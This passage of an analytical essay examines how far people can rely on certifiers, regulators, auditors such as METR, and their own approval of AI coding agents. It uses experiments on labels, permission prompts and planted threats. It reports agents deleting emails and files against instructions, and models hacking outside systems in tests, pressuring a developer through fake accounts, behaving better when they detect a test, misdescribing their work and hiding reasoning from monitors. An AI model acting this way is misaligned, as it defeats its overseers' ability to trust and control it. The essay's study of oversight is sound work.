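People already rely on institutions to handle similar problems. A patient doesn't check her surgeon's exam results, because she assumes that medical schools, licensing boards and courts keep out most incompetent surgeons. Knowles and Richards want something comparable for AI. Developers would document each system, expert auditors with legal powers would inspect the documents, and the auditors' decisions would build up into something like case law. The public would need only a reason to believe that the arrangement works, such as news that auditors had taken a harmful system out of use.

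In Yamagishi's terms, this is assurance. The applicant expects fair treatment because somebody with power over the company is checking it, not because she has judged the program. Knowles and Richards expect public explanations of how a system works to reduce trust, because such explanations imply that people must check the system themselves. But they want people to be able to challenge systems, and they consider lawsuits a useful way to establish norms.

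An obvious reply is that people then have to judge the auditors. Suppose that 200 AI systems are on sale, half of them good and half bad. These invented figures compare a buyer who relies on her own judgment with one who buys whatever a certifier approves:

| How the buyer decides | Good systems accepted, out of 100 | Bad systems accepted, out of 100 | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own judgment | 70 | 40 | 65% |
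| Certificates from a strict certifier | 95 | 20 | 87.5% |
| Certificates after standards have slipped | 95 | 95 | 50% |

While the certifier is strict, a user does much better by following the certificates than by relying on their own modest judgment, and losing that judgment would do them no harm. Once the certifier's standards slip, following the certificates is no better than tossing a coin, and the user would do better with the judgment they have lost.

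A buyer may not notice when a strict certifier becomes lax. The number of certified systems rises from 115 to 190, but it might also rise because developers had built better systems. Somebody has to retest a sample to find out, and one competent tester could do this for every buyer. Among 20 certified systems chosen at random, three or four would be bad under the strict certifier and about ten under the lax one.

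Someone has to judge the institution that certifies AI systems, but that takes far less work than judging every system, and most people can leave it to others. The people who do judge it need access to the systems or to the certifier's records. News of punishments is a poor substitute, because a regulator that bans one system a year may be lenient or may oversee an industry with few bad systems.

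### Experiments on labels

Most experiments on AI labels measure whether a label makes people more willing to use a system. In an early one, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. The study did not measure whether people could tell good systems from bad ones.

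Later results are less favourable to labels. For *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Alina Tausch and colleagues asked 520 people in Germany to imagine they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no label. A second got one certified by TÜV, an organisation well known in Germany for inspecting cars. A third got an AI adviser that had been mathematically proved to work correctly, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

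| Adviser | Trust (1–5) | How well people felt they understood the adviser (1–5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without a label | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified AI | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically verified AI | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The three AI groups did not differ reliably in trust or in the amount they invested, but the group with the verified AI felt they understood the adviser better than the group without a label did. Tausch and colleagues treat this as a benefit. It could also be a hazard, because people who feel they understand a system have less reason to look further, and the study did not check whether participants' understanding was correct.

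Half the participants were then told that the adviser had gained 10% a year over five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the two groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large gap. This one result, which depended partly on luck in the market, affected trust far more than a certificate or a mathematical proof did.

Tausch and colleagues expected a loss to damage trust more when the adviser had a label, because customers would feel let down, but they found no clear sign of this. This part of the study comes close to testing a label on a faulty system, but an adviser can lose money in a bad market without being faulty. Each participant also saw only one adviser, so the study measured trust and imaginary investments, not how well people could tell trustworthy advisers from untrustworthy ones.

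*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports another experiment, in which the system really was faulty. Participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Some saw no label, some saw a notice that they were talking to an AI, and others saw a warning about sycophancy or about its effects.

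The plain notice made no measurable difference to people's opinion of the chatbot. The two warnings lowered moral trust in it by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11. A drop of 0.18 puts the average warned participant's moral trust at about the 43rd percentile of the group without a label. The warnings did not change how well understood participants felt and had little effect on how far the chatbot influenced them. An accurate label therefore changed people's opinion of the system but gave them little protection. Because everyone talked to a sycophantic chatbot, the experiment could not show whether warnings help people tell such a system from a better one.

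Labels can also be wrong. A study of labels on AI-made images, *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), found that users' trust is fragile when images are mislabelled. Distrusting an unreliable label is sensible, but people who then ignore every label lose the help of the correct ones.

None of these studies let people get used to a label and then took it away. Such an experiment would need both good and bad systems to choose between, and a comparison group that had chosen without labels from the start.

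### Whether belief in regulation makes people trust AI

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). About 46% were willing to trust AI systems and 70% thought regulation was necessary, according to The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge*. Current regulation was adequate in the view of 43%, according to Jersey Finance's *Global Study*.

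We can't tell from these percentages whether people distrust AI because they consider it poorly regulated, as Knowles and Richards would predict. The 43% who were satisfied with regulation might all be among the 46% who trusted AI, or none of them might be. Even if the two groups overlapped heavily, some people may give both answers simply because they trust institutions and companies of every kind.

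The survey also found that 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% were making mistakes in their work because of AI. Fewer than half of respondents thought regulation was adequate, so faith in regulators can hardly be the main reason people don't check, and convenience is a simpler explanation.

These figures don't show what people think regulators or certifiers have tested. A 1999 study by Houston and Taylor, cited by Tausch and colleagues, suggests that people often guess wrong. It found that a web seal covering a shop's business and security practices led customers to expect better products. A certificate for an AI system's data protection could similarly lead buyers to expect accurate answers.

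### European certificates

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, creates a formal certificate of this kind. Before selling a "high-risk" system, such as one that ranks job applicants, a company must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The company then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles.

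For most uses the Act lists as high-risk, the company does this assessment itself. Some biometric systems need an outside assessor, and AI in products such as medical devices goes through the checks that already apply to those products. Knowles and Richards consider self-certification an inadequate basis for public trust, and TRUSTe's reliance on websites' self-reports shows why. But a false declaration under the Act can lead to a fine, which gives companies a stronger reason to be honest than TRUSTe's members had.

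Outsiders will see only part of the evidence. The Act provides for a public database that includes companies' declarations and instructions for use, with exceptions for areas such as policing. The technical file, which describes how the company built and tested the system, goes to the authorities on request. A journalist could therefore find out that a company had declared its hiring system compliant, but not how many applicants it had tested the system on.

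Most of these requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### The unpublished American framework

The United States government has a system for testing AI models under rules that the public can't read. In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that officials are to use a classified benchmark of a model's cyber capabilities to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". The order invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine such a model before they release it to other trusted partners.

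Officials finished the detailed framework around the start of August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists what remains unknown as a result, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. Conner calls the arrangement "de facto" licensing, which reflects a common criticism that companies can't really refuse a review described as voluntary.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes how Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the government handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that they revealed the framework only "very partly".

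On 30 October the government withheld another 30 records in full, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one of them was the framework itself, a seven-page document dated 31 July. Protect Democracy had also asked who the "trusted partners" were and what legal authority the framework rested on. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

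Some secrecy about testing is reasonable. Publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help attackers, and developers could train models to pass tests they had seen. These reasons apply much less to a list of the models reviewed or a plain description of what the tests cover.

Without that description, people can easily misread a completed review. The benchmark concerns cyber capabilities, so it may reveal little about whether a model gives accurate medical advice or follows instructions when it is not being monitored. A hospital manager who hears that the government examined a model before its release might assume that the review covered both.

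Developers may not learn much either. The law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) notes that the order provides them with results only "as appropriate" and sets no deadlines for a response. It adds that they have limited ability to challenge a decision that the order covers their model. If the government makes a mistake, the developer, which knows the model best, may lack the records to show it. A similar problem arose in the Horizon cases.

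### What METR saw and could publish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has had far more access to a developer than the public gets. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including figures on computing power and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them.

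Readers can't check most of the basis for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had kept the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know that some evidence is missing and roughly what kind, which they could never learn from a seal on a website. They still can't judge whether the evidence supports a figure of two rather than 1.3. METR wrote that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might reach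 a different conclusion.

METR's access mattered because it could read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which was less definite than the published one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

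In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to that threshold. Knowles and Richards expect expert auditors to make this kind of discovery, although METR has no legal power to make a company act on it.

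The public then has to decide whether to believe METR. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, apart from free use of its models, and has openly criticised the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a survey, such as its sample size and question framing. But METR needs companies to give it access, so it has a reason to avoid offending them.

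Redaction on this scale is avoidable. Earlier in the year, METR tested four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* and reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text. That pilot was also more relevant to trustworthiness, because it examined the risk that AI agents inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. The later assessment mainly concerned how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than how a model behaves without safeguards.

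### If the testers failed

If official reviews became unreliable and METR lost its access, buyers would be better off than bank customers whose insurer has failed, because they can try a released model on their own work. A law firm could give it 100 old contracts and have a lawyer check the results.

Rare failures would be much harder to find. If a model fails independently with probability p on each task, the chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 100 tasks without a failure, the firm can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. It would need about 3,000 tasks without a failure to be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A large bank could afford to run that many tests, but a small charity probably couldn't, and neither would learn much about a model that behaves differently when it detects a test.

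Test results also go out of date. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer about its secretive frontier AI framework* points out that developers can change a model's capabilities after its main training, using little computing power. A buyer who tested a model in March may therefore be using a different one in June.

Regulators could do more if they employed people who know how to test models. The officials who run the classified benchmark presumably know how. But a state regulator or another country's government isn't allowed to read their methods, so it would have to develop its own.

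Journalists can discover that a document is missing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the finished framework was still unpublished. Learning what a missing document contains is harder, and reporters have relied on others for that. They got government records from Protect Democracy's lawsuit and learned about Anthropic's private report from METR.

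For buyers, regulators and journalists, lack of access is a more obvious problem than loss of skill. Few of them ever had the chance to examine a developer's internal evidence, so they had little practice to lose. Their position would be weakest with models that a company uses internally but hasn't released. Outsiders can't test such a model without the company's permission, and if METR were denied access, the public would have only the company's own account of how the model behaves.

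## People who approve and supervise AI agents

Someone who runs an AI agent on her own computer has access that the buyers and journalists in the previous section lack. She can see what the agent asks to do, refuse its requests, and check the results afterwards. If she pays attention, she can learn how the agent behaves.

### What the user sees

Most of the evidence comes from programmers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the original safeguard is the permission prompt. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, it shows the user the proposed action and waits for her answer. She can also run it in a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can access. Afterwards she can read a log of its actions, which sometimes includes its written reasoning.

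Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have used an automatic reviewer by default (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). The reviewer allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries another approach, but after repeated blocks the permission prompts return.

Users can learn more about an agent from some of these safeguards than from others. Unlike a binding contract, a permission prompt shows what the agent was about to do, so a user who reads her prompts gets good evidence about it. With an automatic reviewer, she has less to read but loses some of that evidence. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do next,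 so the user learned something about the agent. If the agent had instead found a safer route without asking, the user might have seen only a finished task.

### How often people approve

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts and attributes this to "approval fatigue". In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. By June, about half of active command-line users had also set up a standing rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

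People give AI agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions. According to jc-aiwiki, a website that summarises the report, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with at least 750 did so in more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% among those with about 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

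Part of this shift may have little to do with trust. Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the settings, and *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), The Greek Courier's reprint of Anthropic's text, notes that some users may simply have been adjusting the product to their preferences. Cautious people may also have given up on agents long before their 750th session, leaving the bolder ones in the experienced group. And a user who no longer approves each step has to interrupt the agent where she would once have clicked "no", so more interruptions don't necessarily mean closer attention.

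The approval rate is even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful. One user reads them all and refuses nine of the harmful ones, along with 21 harmless ones that puzzle her. Another refuses 30 at random, probably none of them harmful. Both users approve 97% of the requests, but d′ is about 3.3 for the first and zero for the second.

### Habit, confidence or a different way of supervising

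Anthropic reads the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. It contrasts this with the agent's plans for whole tasks, which users reject 39% of the time. But the difference may also arise because most single commands are routine and need no refusal, while a plan gives the user something to decide. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, without any thought of danger.

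Experienced users may also have shifted their attention elsewhere. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers' oversight as a changing set of practices that extends from configuration and planning through verification. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, but goes back to approving each step when the work affects other teams. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners also adjusted their oversight to the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. One said that following an agent too closely would make him "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

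A survey of 203 developers suggests that people don't always shift their attention sensibly. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found that among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code can't make up for this, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished program. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without a close look more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently didn't make them careful, though heavy use may explain the pattern, since heavy users may hear of more incidents and also see more prompts and tire of them.

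To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know which requests were harmful and how each user responded to them. If users' confidence is justified, they should approve more of the harmless requests as they gain experience and still refuse the harmful ones. If they are approving out of habit, they should miss more harmful requests as they see more prompts, spend less time on each, and improve after a break. If they have switched to interrupting the agent, they should miss harmful requests at the prompt but stop the agent before it does damage. Records of approvals and interruptions alone aren't enough to test these predictions, and the simplest way to get the missing information is to plant harmful requests.

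### Planted commands and hidden defects

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid professional testers as they worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did no harm.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

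That decline looks like habituation, but it doesn't show that testers became worse at recognising danger. Anthropic does not report how often they refused harmless commands, so we can't calculate d′, which measures how well they told dangerous commands from harmless ones. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early on and 0.5% later. Their d′ would then be about 0.93 both times, and the decline would be entirely due to a growing readiness to approve. People who search images for rare targets show the same pattern. If this is what happened, a tester could recover quickly once something made her more wary.

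The testers had less reason to be careful than most users, since the code wasn't theirs and they had no files to lose. Those who got through 50 prompts may also have clicked fastest from the start. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far too low for a person's approval to count as strong protection.

The results also show that a person would have added little to the automated reviewer. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed, so the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the reviewer alone. If their mistakes had been independent, testers should have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that the reviewer missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

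Anthropic sells the automatic reviewer as part of its product, so it has an interest in this comparison. Its evidence from real use is weaker because users chose between manual approval and the reviewer, and may have kept manual approval for riskier jobs. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the reviewer. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to live systems.

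In a smaller experiment on finished work, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes a defect that passed them. Participants readily noticed the failures, but they often missed the defects that passed and felt highly confident when they did. They missed these defects because they either ran only general checks or misread the evidence.

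In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another said an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". If people need a visible failure to start checking again, a safeguard that removes visible failures may leave mostly failures they don't notice. The experiment did not test this directly, because nobody added or removed a safeguard.

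### Two restrictions that did not hold

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had behaved well for weeks on a test inbox. Her real inbox was much bigger, and the instruction apparently dropped out of the agent's working memory as it processed the mail. It began deleting messages, and she had to run to her computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

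The agent's weeks of good behaviour were real evidence of its trustworthiness. If only an instruction kept it from deleting emails, its restraint was stronger evidence than it would have been with a technical block in place. But those tests used a small inbox, and however closely she watched them, she could not have learned what would happen with a large one. A trial on a copy of the full inbox might have shown her. She could also have seen in advance that the restriction depended entirely on the agent's obedience and that she could not stop the agent from her phone.

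SmarterArticles also reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. Across thousands of test runs, agents exceeded the authority their users had given them 19.2% of the time. The figure depends on the situations the researchers chose, so it doesn't measure how often this happens in everyday use, but it shows that Yue's agent was not an isolated case.

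In the other case, a developer had told Claude Code to change only a test copy of a project, but in September 2026 it deleted about 48,000 of the real files in 103 seconds (Cross, 2026, *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*). SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to the agent's handling of junctions. A junction looks like an ordinary folder but leads to files stored elsewhere, and the agent misjudged where the copy ended.

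A permission prompt might not have saved the files, because a request to delete something inside the test copy would have looked harmless. The developer could have recognised the danger only by checking where the folders led. There was no time to interrupt, because the files disappeared at more than 460 a second. Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that in April another coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Experienced users who interrupt instead of approving each step can stop slow mistakes, but not deletions this fast.

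Backups protect people without requiring them to judge the agent. In November 2026 Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, who had asked it to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Baude recovered the files because Dropbox, an online storage service, kept earlier versions out of the agent's reach. The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed seem to appreciate this kind of protection. When asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

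Specialists can be wrong about a restriction too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic believed the tests ran offline, and the models were told so, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet. The evidence was already in the logs. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and discovered the fourth, from January, only after it came across more transcripts in August. Logs help only if someone reviews them, and no person could read the 481 million transcripts Anthropic eventually searched, so it used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

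### Agents that notice a test

A careful user might test an agent, or look up its results on someone else's tests, before giving it more freedom. But some models behave differently when they detect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of tests meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

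*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that tempted models to cheat. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single task, and the author calls it very tentative.

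The odds formula from the section on monitored behaviour shows how much such a difference matters. Suppose a buyer thinks her model is equally likely to be one that never cheats or one that cheats at Fable 5.2's rates. After ten clean runs, she should be 98% sure that she has the honest one if the runs didn't include the announcement, but only 67% sure if they did. The first players in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust games, who forgot that their partners knew about the monitoring, would probably have been about equally confident in both cases.

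People can also miss bad conduct that has been recorded. On a wider set of tasks, peralice found so little cheating that the few flagged runs at first looked like mistakes by the automatic grader. This was partly because of what Fable 5.2 had said about its own work. A closer look showed that the grader was right and the model had misdescribed its solutions.

An observer has to know how much a test changed the model's behaviour to discount the result properly, and that information is often missing. Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a choice, up from 32–36% in three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

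In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better when investigators examined them, but Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

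Bad behaviour in a test is still informative, just as defecting despite a fine is. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it targeted were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it acknowledged that real people would suffer. The researchers recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

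### Harder to monitor

Users and automatic reviewers depend on what an agent's actions and written reasoning reveal. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that monitorability was declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

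*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, summarises findings that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at leaving things out of it when told to. In simulated tests, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. It also reports that in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every run whether someone was evaluating it, and that OpenAI found its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew of a monitor.

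The Institute measured what models can do when researchers instruct them to, not how often they hide anything in ordinary use. It still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

A user would find the decline hard to notice. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that an agent's displayed reasoning helps people only if they can keep up with it and understand it. Shorter explanations are easier to follow, so a user may feel she understands the agent better just as its explanations start leaving more out.

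## Keeping judgment in use, and when its loss is worth accepting

When an agent's explanations leave things out, a company may prefer to rely on filters and monitors rather than its staff. The staff may then get worse at catching errors. The company can still be safer overall, depending on how often the safeguards fail and what happens when they do.

### How often a safeguard can fail

Suppose an AI system produces 100 harmful outputs. Users without a safeguard catch 60% of them, so 40 get through. A safeguard stops 95 of the 100. Users who rely on it catch only 20% of the remaining five, so four get through. When the safeguard is down, the same users face all 100 and still catch 20%, so 80 get through, twice as many as if they had never had the safeguard.

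If the safeguard is down for a share q of the time, the average number that gets through is 4(1 − q) + 80q. This reaches 40 when q is about 47%. A safeguard that is down less often reduces average harm, even though it cuts users' catch rate by two thirds.

Safeguards may fail at the worst times, such as during an attack. If harmful outputs are ten times as common while the safeguard is down, 800 get through per 10,000, compared with 400 for users who never had one. The break-even point falls to about 8%, assuming the attack would have come anyway. If attackers strike only because the safeguard is down, users without one would have faced no surge, and the break-even point is about 4.5%.

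The general formula, for a danger that would have risen anyway, is:

q ÷ (1 − q) = [(1 − u) − (1 − s)(1 − r)] ÷ [k(u − r)]

Here u is the share of harmful outputs that users catch without a safeguard, r is the share they catch once they rely on it, s is the share the safeguard stops, and k is how many times more common harmful outputs are during failures.

The answer depends heavily on these inputs. Skitka's students missed 3% of events when they worked alone and 41% of the events their aid failed to announce. With similar rates and a safeguard that stops 95%, relying on the safeguard is worse once it is down more than about 2% of the time, because people who catch nearly everything gain little from help. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while its automatic reviewer blocked 89%. At those rates, the reviewer is better unless it is down more than about 85% of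 the time, even if people who rely on it catch nothing.

A company can estimate s by testing the safeguard on known harmful outputs. It is much harder to find out how far users' catch rate falls after months of reliance, how often the safeguard will go through periods of unnoticed failure, and how dangerous those periods will be.

Averages can also mislead a company that can't survive one very bad day. Suppose the safeguard is down 1% of the time, the system produces 10,000 outputs a day, and the company would go bankrupt if more than 500 harmful ones got through in a day. On average, the safeguard is far better than users' judgment. But if it fails on a day when harmful outputs surge tenfold, users who rely on it let 800 through and the company goes bankrupt, while users who had kept their judgment would let through only 400. This company has good reason to want both the safeguard and users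 who still exercise judgment.

### Practising with failures

One way to keep people alert is to let them experience failures during training. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and named the cause. All the students were told the aid could fail, and for half of them it also missed two of the ten faults during an hour of training.

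The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two more faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for a third:

| What the aid did | Students only told about failures | Students who had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a fault for the first time | 80% failed to notice | 18% failed to notice |
| Missed a fault for the second time | 22% failed to notice | 18% failed to notice |
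| Gave a wrong diagnosis | About three quarters followed it | About three quarters followed it |

By the second missed fault, the students who had only been told about failures had almost caught up. They had learned about as much from a single real failure as the others had from the training. The training is therefore most valuable where the first real failure would be very harmful.

The practice did not carry over to wrong diagnoses. Students who had experienced missed faults looked up about a third more information while the aid was silent, but they checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than other students. They had apparently become wary only of the aid missing faults. Bahner and colleagues don't report how often students raised an alarm when nothing was wrong, so d′ can't be calculated. But the extra information gave students a better basis for judgment than suspicion alone. With only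 23 students, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Practice with wrong diagnoses seems to help people catch them. In a later experiment on the same kind of task, *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010), the aid gave half of 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave all of them a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 students who had already seen it fail followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%).

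The early failure lowered students' trust in the aid, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses for that trust to recover. Their checking did not decline as trust returned, so a survey of their trust alone would have missed the failure's lasting effect. Over two hours, they looked up 97% of the information needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92% for students who had seen no failure, and they did not take reliably longer.

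Students who had seen the aid work well 20 times were no more likely to follow its final mistake than students who had seen it work well five times, so a longer good record did not make them more careless within one session. Five of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked up everything they needed to reject it, so a rule requiring people to open the right records would not have helped them. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen.

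Reichenbach and colleagues don't report how often students rejected correct diagnoses, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from students being readier to reject any diagnosis. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training and instructions can't prevent people from following automation into errors. The two experiments suggest that practice can still reduce these errors for the kinds of failure people have practised.

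### Planted threats

Besides training people once, an organisation can plant fake failures in their daily work. Many airports do this in baggage screening. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards whether the weapon was fake.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners caught 79% of the real items on average. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the planted images would be expected to catch about 85%.

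The planted images therefore give some indication of which screeners are good at finding weapons, but not of whether planting them made anyone better at it, because there was no comparison group that worked without them. Detection of planted images rose to around 90% over the four years, but screeners may have come to recognise images they had seen before. In earlier research, screeners judged about a third of such images to look unrealistic.

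The airport also recorded only whether screeners caught the planted weapons, so someone who stopped every bag would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues point out that, without false-alarm data, we can't tell whether a high score reflects skill at telling weapons from harmless items or a tendency to stop more bags.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports laboratory experiments that did measure false alarms. Students searched for a rare letter among similar ones, and planted targets with feedback helped them find more of the real ones. In one experiment, the share of real targets they found rose from 68% to 76%, with no reliable change in false alarms. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at looking in the right places.

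The lack of extra false alarms is weaker evidence of better discrimination than it appears, because false alarms were around 1% in most of these experiments. If students had merely become readier to report a target, a rise in the hit rate from 68% to 76% would have come with a rise in false alarms from 1% to about 1.8%, which is hard to detect in 32 people. The eye movements are stronger evidence.

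The improvement was also narrow. When students searched for two letters and the experimenters planted only one, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. This suggests that planting file-deletion requests among an AI agent's real requests would help users notice deletions, but perhaps not requests to send a password to a stranger.

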